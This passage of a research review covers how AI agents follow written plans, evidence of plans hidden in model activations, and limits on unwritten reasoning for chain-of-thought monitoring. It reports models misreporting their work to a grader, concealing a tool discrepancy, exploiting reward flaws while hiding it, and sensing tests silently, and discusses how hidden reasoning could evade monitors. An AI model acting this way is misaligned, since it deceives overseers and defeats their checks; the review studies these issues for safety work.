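These rates depend on what counts as following a plan, which people often disagree about. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71% of them. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.35. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. Liu and colleagues got near-perfect agreement because they asked an easier question, which was what kind of action the agent had taken. Someone reviewing a coding agent's work has to answer the harder question of whether the agent followed its plan.

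### What enforcement changes

Oota and colleagues compared these runs with runs in which a program controls the order of work. The program has four versions. The predefined version carries out a fixed list of steps, and the sequential version lets the model revise the remaining steps after each result. The hierarchical version assigns subgoals to workers. The search version has the model write up to four competing plans, runs each from a fresh start, and uses a model to pick the best attempt.

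The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on two of the benchmarks. "Model's choice" means the model selected one of the four versions for each task. "Best version" means the single version that did best when the program used it for every task.

| Benchmark and model | No written plan | Plan in context | Model's choice, enforced | Best version, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 44.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 91.8 (search) |
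| ALFWorld, Qwen | 53.5 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 79.6 (search) |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 11.2 | 15.3 | 56.0 | 60.0 (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek | 38.4 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen | 17.9 | 22.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemma | 12.7 | 12.6 | 25.7 | 29.0 (hierarchical) |

A plan in the context made little difference in most of the results. For DeepSeek, the best enforced version raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. Those figures assume that someone already knows which version works best. When the models chose the version themselves, they did no better than assigning the same mix of versions to tasks at random.

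Much of the gain probably comes from features of these programs other than holding the agent to its plan. The predefined version comes closest to testing enforcement alone, because it only carries out a list. With it, DeepSeek solved 55.6% of the ALFWorld tasks and 37.2% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 48.0% and 36.0% when the plan was only in its context. On WebArena, its success rate fell from 47.2% to 37.2%. Gemma's success rate on ALFWorld rose far more, from 15.3% to 51.5%, so enforcement may matter most for models that are poor at staying on task.

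The search version also gets several attempts at each task. To check how much this helps, Oota and colleagues ran the plain ReAct agent three times per task and had the same judge pick the best attempt. On ALFWorld, this brought DeepSeek to 52.6%, so extra attempts explain only a small part of the search version's gain to 91.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, it brought DeepSeek to 41.0%, which accounts for more than half of the gain from 36.0% to 44.2%. Restarting from the same state also isn't always possible outside a simulation, because some real actions are irreversible.

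Agents often left plans unfinished even when a program enforced them. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's hierarchical plans averaged 13.7 steps, and the agent completed about two. It finished the whole plan in only 0.5% of runs, though this version solved 44% of the tasks. The program guarantees the order in which it hands out steps, but the agent may run out of actions or solve the problem before finishing the plan. Oota and colleagues inferred the order from the program's design and did not check these runs with the method they used for the unenforced plans.

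This enforcement is looser than in the security designs, because the program controls only the order of the steps.

### Training agents to follow plans

Developers can also train a model to follow whatever plan is in its context. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, and the hardest goal is to mine a diamond.

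At each turn, the model can write a new plan before it acts or act without writing one. A plan stays in the context until the model replaces it. Paglieri and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 1,024 games played by a larger model, which wrote a new plan every 2 to 12 steps. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding progress in the game.

Both stages were necessary. After both, the model that could write plans earned 0.387 of the maximum reward, compared with 0.298 for a model trained the same way without plans. When Paglieri and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the agent did worse with plans (0.210) than without them (0.274), so being able to write plans does not by itself teach a model to use them.

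The trained agent never mined a diamond by itself, but it did when a person wrote its plans. The person gave short instructions, such as "Go east and look for iron", and replaced them as the game went on, until the agent made an iron pickaxe and reached the diamond. In another game, it followed instructions to enter a cave and seal itself in with stone for the night, which it had never done in training. Agents that had completed only the imitation stage of training followed human plans less reliably.

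This is direct but limited evidence that a written plan can be editable, because new text led to behaviour that the agent did not produce alone. The diamond came after about 20 attempts, and Paglieri and colleagues do not report how often the agent followed each instruction. The person also contributed knowledge of the game and could correct the plan every few moves, which is closer to supervising someone throughout a job than to approving a plan at the start.

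Paglieri and colleagues also trained agents with a small penalty for each token of planning, like the penalty λ in the earlier calculation. The agents wrote fewer and shorter plans, but their scores hardly changed. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the agents had absorbed the planning into their weights. They did not examine the network, so the agents may instead have learned good habits or dropped plans they no longer needed. In any of these cases, a person would have less text to read or rewrite, and could not detect the change from the scores.

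### Adaptation, drift and concealment

An agent may depart from its plan because it has learned something new, for example that the leap-year bug is in a different file. An overseer should usually allow this kind of adaptation. An agent may also drift, losing track of the plan in a long context or falling back on a routine from training. A reminder may correct this. Or the agent may have written the plan to satisfy an overseer while pursuing another aim. Such concealment is a reason to stop the agent.

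In one of Oota and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, the agent seems to have adapted sensibly to what it found and then drifted from its plan. It had to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can. Its plan allowed for the tomato being either in the fridge or on the countertop. It opened the fridge, moved on to the countertop and took the tomato from there. It then heated the tomato, opened and closed the microwave several times, and heated the tomato again. After 20 actions it had still not gone to the garbage can.

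The compliance scores cannot separate these cases. An agent that skips the reproduction test because the bug is obvious gets the same score as one that forgets it. In other results from Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 mini's tendency to skip the test on easy bugs looks like adaptation. The benefit of reminders suggests drift, because repeating a plan should have little effect on an agent that has good reason to depart from it.

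Paglieri and colleagues tried to separate adaptation from drift. They had GPT-5 mini read records of the games and judge whether the agent had completed each plan within 15 steps, and whether each new plan was justified. The agent completed 20% of its plans and replaced another 41% for good reason, such as meeting a monster or running low on food. It neither completed the remaining 39% or so nor had a clear reason to replace them. These figures depend on one model's judgement, and that model had to infer the agent's reasons from the records.

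An agent that carries out its plan badly can also seem to have drifted from it. In one Crafter game, the agent planned to make an iron pickaxe and noted that this required a furnace. It collected the iron, then tried to make the pickaxe without a furnace nearby. It was still pursuing its plan, and a reminder of the plan might not have helped.

None of the three studies can detect concealment. The tasks gave the agents no competing goal and no overseer to deceive, so the low rates of plan-following give no reason to suspect deception. The measures would also miss careful deception. An agent that completed all four phases in order but hid a security flaw in the patch would get a perfect compliance score of 1, though its reasoning text might reveal the motive.

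Further experiments could better distinguish drift, adaptation and concealment. Drift should become rarer when the scaffold repeats the plan, as Liu and colleagues found. Adaptation should stop when researchers remove the surprise that prompted it. Concealment is harder to test for, but it would be strong evidence if an agent departed from its plan only when it expected nobody to check.

### What a user approves

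A written plan influences what an agent does to some degree, but the agent may still skip steps, reorder them or add others. A user who approves the plan has therefore not approved the actions that follow. The studies of human approval showed that people often accept flawed plans, but even a perfect reviewer could not be sure that the agent would follow the plan.

A plan's apparent quality is also a poor guide to the result. Oota and colleagues had a model rate the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. DeepSeek's plans averaged 2.84 when the scaffold only placed them in the context, and the agent solved 48% of the tasks. Its search plans averaged 2.53, and the agent solved about 91% of the tasks in the rated runs. Within each arrangement, the correlation between a plan's rating and success on the task was at most 0.18.

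An overseer could compare the agent's actions with the plan as it works. But an alarm triggered by every departure would have gone off in 75% to 88% of Oota and colleagues' runs on SWE-bench Verified, even though they had given the agents no reason to misbehave. That many alarms would probably cause approval fatigue. Liu and colleagues propose tracking compliance during a run, so that the scaffold can repeat or revise the plan when a harmful departure appears. They advise against training agents to maximise compliance, because strict compliance is neither necessary nor always useful.

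All of these rates come from models below the frontier. Liu and colleagues used a small version of GPT-5, two older DeepSeek models and a small coding model. Oota and colleagues used small or inexpensive open models, and Paglieri and colleagues trained a model with only 8 billion parameters. More capable models should lose track of plans less often and are unlikely to get the format of a tool call wrong. But they may also adapt more, and more training on whole tasks could give them stronger routines of their own, so the share of runs that match the plan could rise or fall.

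For the most important steps, a scaffold can check the action itself. In the calendar repair, it could reject a patch unless a new test fails on the old code and passes on the new code. This would catch a skipped test whether the cause was adaptation, drift or concealment. It would not show whether the test was good or what else the patch contained.

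## What has been found of plans inside the network

When an agent departs from its written plan, it may be following another plan that exists only in its activations. Researchers can look for such a plan by training a probe to predict a later word from the activations at an earlier one. Hanna and Ameisen argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that a successful prediction does not establish planning. A probe could predict the future output of a model that always writes the same word, or one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although neither model has to plan. Probes can also find information that the network carries but never uses.

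### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen require causal evidence of both forward and backward planning. The model's representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may represent Austin as soon as it has processed "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This meets only the first condition, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

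The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" can meet both in the same way as the answer "It is an elephant". "A" is more common than "an" in English, so a model that chose the article by frequency would write "a" after "is".

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find representations of upcoming words. A transcoder is an extra network that learns to reproduce the output of one part of a layer from a long list of numbers, almost all of which are zero for any given text. Each number, called a feature, ideally stands for a single concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. They can then draw a feature circuit, a diagram of which features strengthen which others between the prompt and the next word. In the accountant example, features for "accountant" strengthen features that raise the probability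 of "an".

Researchers can then intervene while the model writes by setting a feature to zero, multiplying it, or adding a chosen pattern to the activations. Adding a pattern to push the output in a particular direction is called steering.

### The first causal case

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported the first causal evidence of latent planning in a language model. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

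When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed too, since "like a starving" sets up an animal and doesn't fit "habit". When they injected a representation of "green", the model produced that word, even though it neither rhymes nor fits the context.

This meets both conditions, but the evidence came from a few examples in one model. Maar and colleagues note that outsiders cannot reproduce it because the model's weights are private. Later studies therefore used open models.

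### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest never wrote "an", and only the largest wrote it in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Smaller models sometimes failed even when they had the answer. In a similar task, models below 14 billion parameters could work out how many dogs were left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

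Setting the features for the coming noun to zero made "an" less likely where it was correct. In cases the models got wrong, multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help. Neither change had much effect where the correct article was "a". The plan seems to matter mainly when it has to override the model's default.

The "accountant" features seem to raise the probability of "an" largely through other features, because the effect became much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the others. The model probably isn't treating "an accountant" as one long word either, since they found the same kind of mechanism for "is 1" in a sentence about dogs, and it is hard to believe that the model treats that phrase as a single word. Their experiments on the Spanish articles "el" and "la" were less successful.

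The planned noun in these tests comes right after the article, whereas a couplet requires a model to plan its rhyme most of a line ahead.

### Rhyming couplets in open models

Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines to follow with a rhyming second line, and the largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. Its feature circuits suggest that it usually starts the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, some features signal that the line is about to end. They direct attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text, back to the end of the first line, and the model then retrieves the sound it has to match.

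To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these features influence the rhyme. Steering also changed words in the middle of the next line, but the new words did not prepare for the new rhyme. With the steering still in place, the models were just as likely to reach that rhyme from the original line as from the changed one. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models planned forward but showed little backward planning.

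Maar and colleagues studied 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and concluded that implicit planning is universal. Their method does not need transcoders. To steer a model from rhyme 1 to rhyme 2, they average its activations over first lines that end in each sound and compute

s = 1.5 × (average for rhyme 2 − average for rhyme 1).

The researchers add a steering vector, s, to the activations at one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. In one example, the first line ended in "wing" and Gemma2 9B, an open Google model, continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most of the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering.

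Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model complete what was left. If the remaining words had prepared for the rhyme, the model should often produce that rhyme without the first line. All the models did so more often than chance, and steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

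The two groups' conclusions differ partly because their tests measure different things. Maar and colleagues test whether a line by itself favours the intended rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen test whether the changed line makes that rhyme more likely when they are already steering the model towards it. Strong steering could hide a small effect from the line.

Both groups also found that the rhyme has most of its influence late in the line. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect in four couplets to two attention heads, which mattered at only a few positions, usually near the end of the line. In larger models, Hanna and Ameisen found features that promote a word such as "night" shortly before it appears, so that the model writes "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets. The evidence from open models is therefore stronger for planning a closing phrase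 than for planning a whole line.

### Where the rhyme is stored

Steering at the last word of the first line leaves some doubt about whether a plan exists. Changing the activations there would alter the rhyme whether the model had stored a plan for the second line at that word or only looked back at it when producing the rhyme. The line break is a better place to test, because it has no sound of its own. Steering there had a pronounced effect in only two of the model sizes that Maar and colleagues tested, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

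In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probes to study rhyme planning in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The probes could predict the rhyme word from the activations at the line break, an average of eight tokens before the model wrote it. The signal grew stronger with model size in all three families.

Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at one position with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing them at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in early layers. From around layer 30, that effect fell sharply and replacing the activations at the line break began to work instead, producing the other rhyme 63% of the time at its peak. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the word to the line break.

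In the other models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the activations at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme, which still depended on the last word of the first line. Yet a probe could predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break, so an overseer who relied on the probe would have mistaken information the model wasn't using for a plan.

The 63% figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 78%, because it rests on five pairs of prompts. The difference between models is much larger than that uncertainty. Size alone does not determine where a model stores such information, since the 70-billion-parameter model lacked the mechanism that the 27-billion-parameter model had.

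### Planning and improvisation in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for planning in Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. They count a feature as part of a plan if it promotes a later word and if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later word. They call the behaviour improvisation if a feature affects the later word only immediately before the model writes it.

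Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" had no causal effect until the last word, so Nainani and colleagues classed the rhyme as improvised, but the circuit did contain features for sounds. Maar and colleagues count a planned sound as a plan, whereas Nainani and colleagues looked for a planned word. Some of the disagreement about small models may come from this difference.

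On simple programming problems, Gemma-2-2B sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, and could switch between the two from one token to the next. One problem was to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, which the correct program does by first sorting them. A feature that promotes "sort" was already active before the model wrote the program's first word, "digits". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model began with a different variable and wrote a program that failed the tests.

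Other examples are less clear. In a program for tetrahedral numbers, a sequence with a known formula, the earliest feature that met the criteria was in the network's first layer, at the word "find" in the prompt. The network has done very little processing by that point, so the feature is unlikely to represent part of the formula. Suppressing it may have disrupted something more general. Nainani and colleagues exclude cases in which suppression produces nonsense or the later word already appears in the prompt, but suppressing a feature can damage a computation and still leave the text fluent.

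These programs resemble an agent's work more than couplets do, but the planned items are still single tokens such as "sort", and the plans end within a few lines of code.

### How far ahead models plan

In ordinary text, activations appear to contain little information about words far ahead. When Ma and Rui trained probes on a general collection of text, the probes' accuracy fell steadily as they predicted further ahead. At eight tokens ahead, they did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

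Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found that the distance depends on the task. They compressed blocks of activations into a small set of codes, then measured how much information the codes for a prompt share with the codes for later text. For two codes A and B, this mutual information is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero if knowing one code says nothing about the other. When a task required looking further ahead, the activations before the first output token contained information about tokens well beyond the next one. When the task depended on local grammar, the information was mostly about the next token. The activations also kept information about correct answers that the model did not give. An overseer who found one possible course of action in the activations could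 therefore not assume that the model would take it.

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) argues that planning strengthens as a model writes, because its own text is more familiar to it than a person's prompt. In the experiment, two small models each produced sequences of 60 guesses at people's heights. Early in a sequence, activations were poor predictors of the number eight tokens later. Towards the end, they explained about 80% of the variation in that number for one model and nearly all of it for the other. But the models always chose the most probable token, so the sequences may have settled into regular patterns, which would make later numbers easy to predict without any plan, as in the counting example.

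Neither study changed the activations to see what happened to the output. The studies suggest where long plans might exist, but only an intervention could show that a model uses them.

### Turning activations into text

Like the Sokoban experiments, these probes and steering vectors require researchers to guess what a plan might be about. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic tool that does not need this guess and produces a written description of a model's activations.

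The tool uses two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The first receives the activations h at one token and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second receives only the description and produces an estimate R(z) of the original activations. Training reduces the error

‖h − R(z)‖².

If the description leaves out something important, the second network should rebuild the activations less accurately. The trained versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in them.

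This formula doesn't require the description to be true or readable. The two networks could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now train both networks on ordinary summaries first. They also check for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French. These edits made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning.

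A bigger problem is that the descriptions often make false claims about the text the model has processed, and more training did not reduce the rate. Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recur at several tokens are more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such reference for claims about what the model intends to do.

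They can, however, edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the carrot couplet and obtained a description at the line break that mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. In one case it wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd or incoherent.

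Steering with the word "mouse" might simply make that word more likely everywhere. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not tell it to choose them. The original behaviour was fragile and did not recur when the researchers used the model through Anthropic's public service.

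### Unwritten intentions

Anthropic also used the tool while testing Claude Mythos Preview before release. In one case, the model was told not to use macros, a type of programming shortcut, but it used one anyway and added a line to its program saying that it had not. According to the descriptions of its activations, the model was reasoning about how a grader would judge the work and treated the false line as a way to mislead the grader. None of this reasoning appeared in its written output. Anthropic reported the case in the model's system card, which describes its tests and risks.

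Another case shows how the timing of a representation can help distinguish a plan from a reaction. Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inferred that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning in advance to deceive. A separate analysis of feature circuits supported part of this account by showing that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool and relied more on that result.

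The tool also detected signs that a model suspected it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 tokens per response from Opus 4.6. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, more than 5% of the responses showed such signs, and in seven of those sets the model never mentioned a test in its written text. But in Anthropic's blackmail test, the tool found less suspicion than the model had openly expressed, because the 50 tokens usually missed the relevant passage. A monitor that samples activations could miss a plan for the same reason.

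The strongest test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. AI agents investigating this model could identify its hidden aim with the help of the activation descriptions, even without access to its training data. But the descriptions did not help them find significantly more of the individual behaviours that followed from that aim.

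Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) present another tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It lists words that a model is ready to write at a given point, whether or not it goes on to write them. A Jacobian measures how much each output number would change if each input number changed slightly, and the lens averages these effects over many positions in text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Claude can describe the internal patterns the lens picks out and can change them on request. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary work in which a later version of the lens was better at revealing intermediate steps in unwritten reasoning.

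A list of words leaves out much of what makes something a plan. If the lens showed "test" and "delete" while an agent was repairing the calendar program, an overseer would still not know whether the agent intended to delete a test, had decided against it or had just read a warning about it.

### Editing a plan through its activations

The rhyme experiments give a rough idea of how reliably researchers can change an unwritten plan when they know what it concerns.

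| Study | Model | What the researchers changed | How often the new rhyme appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 8 and 14 billion parameters | Rhyme features at the end of the first line | About 40% |
| Maar and colleagues | Most of 23 open models | Activations at one token near the end of the first line | About as often as the model normally rhymes |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma-3-27B | Activations at the line break | 63% at the best layer |
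| Ma and Rui | Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Activations at the line break | Almost never |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | The written description of the activations at the line break | About half the time |

The studies used different prompts and standards of success, so the table does not rank the methods. Researchers had to find a suitable position, layer and strength to make an edit work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried replacing the activations completely instead of adding a steering vector. This failed on Opus 4.6 but worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where earlier research had located the relevant layer.

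Editing an agent's plan would be harder because the agent calls its model many times. The unedited text stays in the context, and the network would recompute the original activations from it at the next call. The scaffold would have to repeat the edit at every call, unless the first changed action was enough to change the later ones.

### From single words to an agent's plan

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed for a complete account of how neural networks work, which has proved difficult. Over the past year, the team has moved towards tools and other research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

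One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's output may become less effective as the model leaves more of its reasoning unwritten. Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That assessment fits the published tests, in which descriptions contained false details and edits often failed.

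Another obstacle is the amount of text the method has to generate. At about 500 tokens per description, describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, so on a long agent run they have to choose which parts to examine.

The causal experiments also concern much smaller plans than a working agent's. They involve an article, a rhyme, the next operation in a short program or the choice between an odd and an even number. The macro case concerns a real intention to mislead, but the evidence for it is a set of descriptions. In the calendar repair, the same kind of experiment would have to connect a representation to later actions, for example a step that weakens a test and the edits leading up to it. The agent might make dozens of tool calls in between, each adding text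 that could carry part of the plan or replace it.

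## How much reasoning a model can do without writing it down

The plans that researchers have found in activations are short, and finding them usually took a good guess about where to look. Even without interpreting activations, anyone who knows a network's structure can estimate how long an unwritten plan could be, because the structure limits how many steps of reasoning the network can complete before it has to produce a word. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) bases part of its case for monitoring on this limit.

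### Why a long chain of reasoning has to pass through text

In a standard transformer, each layer works on the output of the layer below and can also use what lower layers computed at earlier positions in the text. If every step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, the calculation moves up at least one layer per step and eventually reaches the top. It can then continue only if the model writes a token, which is fed back in at the bottom layer.

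A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out a chain of up to 60 × 1,000 = 60,000 layer steps, each depending on the one before. But only about 60 of those steps in a row can happen without passing through a written token. If the model has to answer in a single token, the whole calculation is limited to a chain of about 60 steps. A longer prompt does not raise this limit, because extra tokens let the network do more work in parallel without adding layers.

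Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking aloud from the propensity to do it. A model that could name the capital of Texas at once may still write two sentences first, out of a habit from training. Such habits help a monitor, but a penalty on long reasoning or the model's awareness that someone reads its reasoning could remove them. Necessity does not depend on habit, so a 60-layer model always needs at least 167 tokens to complete a task that takes 10,000 dependent layer steps, and those tokens have to carry intermediate results.

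Korbak and colleagues argue that people can understand these tokens by default because models learn language from human writing and so tend to use words in their ordinary sense. The structure of the network does not ensure this. They use the term "externalized reasoning property" for the combined claim that, on sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory and people can understand it by default.

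A model with this property could still write down only the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part in its activations. It is unclear whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of them do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage or a model copying its weights off its developer's computers. But they expect the share of dangerous actions that need little reasoning to grow as people trust AI systems with higher-stakes tasks.

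### Measuring the unwritten part

Layers are a crude unit because one layer can do much more than another and designers disagree about what counts as one. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind replace layers with a measure from complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computation problems require.

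A neural network can be treated as a circuit of simple gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to an output, so work done in parallel does not add to the depth. Adding up n numbers takes a depth of log₂ n, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

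Consider a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function to the result, which gives a depth of 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds them (2) and applies a function (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them (2), for a depth of 3.

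The total is 9. A network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function without being enormously larger than the network. Without the size limit, any network would count as shallow, because a giant table could list the answer to every possible input.

To get from depth to opaque serial depth, Brown-Cohen and colleagues mark certain points in the computation as interpretable, such as the tokens a model writes. For each interpretable point u, let f_u be the function that computes it from the interpretable points before it. Then

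opaque serial depth = max over u of Depth(f_u).

A model's opaque depth is the longest stretch of dependent computation between two points that people can read. A model that writes a lot can have a very large total depth but a small opaque depth.

For Google's open Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds ranging from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The bound for the largest model is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the context, so doubling the context adds only 20. These are limits on what the models could do between tokens, and they don't measure how much of that capacity the models use.

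Planning may be especially hard for a shallow network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result that no shallow circuit can solve the general problem of choosing the best actions when their outcomes are partly random, assuming a widely believed but unproved conjecture. The result concerns the hardest cases as the problem grows, so an agent's actual task may be much easier. But it suggests that a model facing an unfamiliar and complicated situation could not work out the whole plan in one pass.

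### Deciding what counts as readable

The measure depends heavily on which points count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide, both of which require judgement. One is to test whether someone who sees only the text at a given point can answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to examine what training optimised the text to do. Text that a model learned to write by imitating people is probably understandable, but this becomes less likely as developers add more training that rewards only correct answers.

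*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, by Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes a rule people can apply before a model is trained. An output counts as a readable bottleneck if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, including prose, code and images. The developer must not add outputs that lack this origin, such as invented tokens or raw activations, or retrain the model to treat its words as a code for some other kind of data. Training must also not send gradients, the signals that adjust a network's weights, back through the output as if it were a continuous internal state.

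The resulting measure is called NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node-separated". For a standard transformer it is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token inside the network, S is the length of the text, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 60 layers, d = 8,192 and S = 131,072, this gives 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Sheffield and colleagues allow a wider range of gates than Brown-Cohen and colleagues did, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

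No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have mostly increased the total amount of reasoning by having models write more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, scores high because of long but tiny calculations. Sheffield and colleagues attribute this to a fault in their definition of NLS depth.

The rule also deliberately counts a chain of thought as readable even if it has become garbled during training, so low NLS depth does not mean an overseer can follow the text. The measure also stays the same when developers train a model to do several written steps in a single pass, as in the method Huang and colleagues analysed. NLS depth measures only the number of layers, and that training gets more useful work out of the existing ones.

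Sheffield and colleagues apply the measure to a whole AI system, including its memory and any agents that work together. Text summaries, notes and messages add nothing to the depth, but stored activations do, because a later call can continue the calculation from where an earlier one stopped. The encrypted item that Codex carries forward from a long session could contain either text or activations. Text encrypted by OpenAI would add no depth by this definition, but activations could lengthen the unwritten chain every time the scaffold shortens the context.

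### Architectures that remove the limit

A different architecture could let a model reason much longer without writing anything down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how opaque depth grows in several architectures. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, and D how many numbers represent each token inside the network. The last column applies the simpler count of layer steps to a model with 60 layers and 1,000 tokens.

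| Design | Growth of opaque depth | Unwritten steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L(log T + log D) | About 60 |
| Recurrent layers, which pass a hidden state from each token to the next | (L + T) log D | About 1,060 |
| Latent chain of thought, in which hidden states replace the written reasoning | LT(log T + log D) | About 60,000 |
| Memory of activations that lasts from one call to the next | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

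*Full-bandwidth Transformer*, by Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), describes a design that can reason in hidden states while writing ordinary text. In a standard model, the last layer outputs a long list of numbers at each token, but only the chosen token is fed back into the first layer. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a list of 2,048 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold more than 32,000 bits.

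The full-bandwidth transformer feeds back both. If eₜ is the list of numbers that represents the latest token and hₜ₋₁ is the last layer's previous output, the next input is

uₜ = (W_H hₜ₋₁) ⊙ σ(W_G eₜ).

W_H and W_G are tables of learned weights, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The token controls how much of each number from the hidden state is kept.

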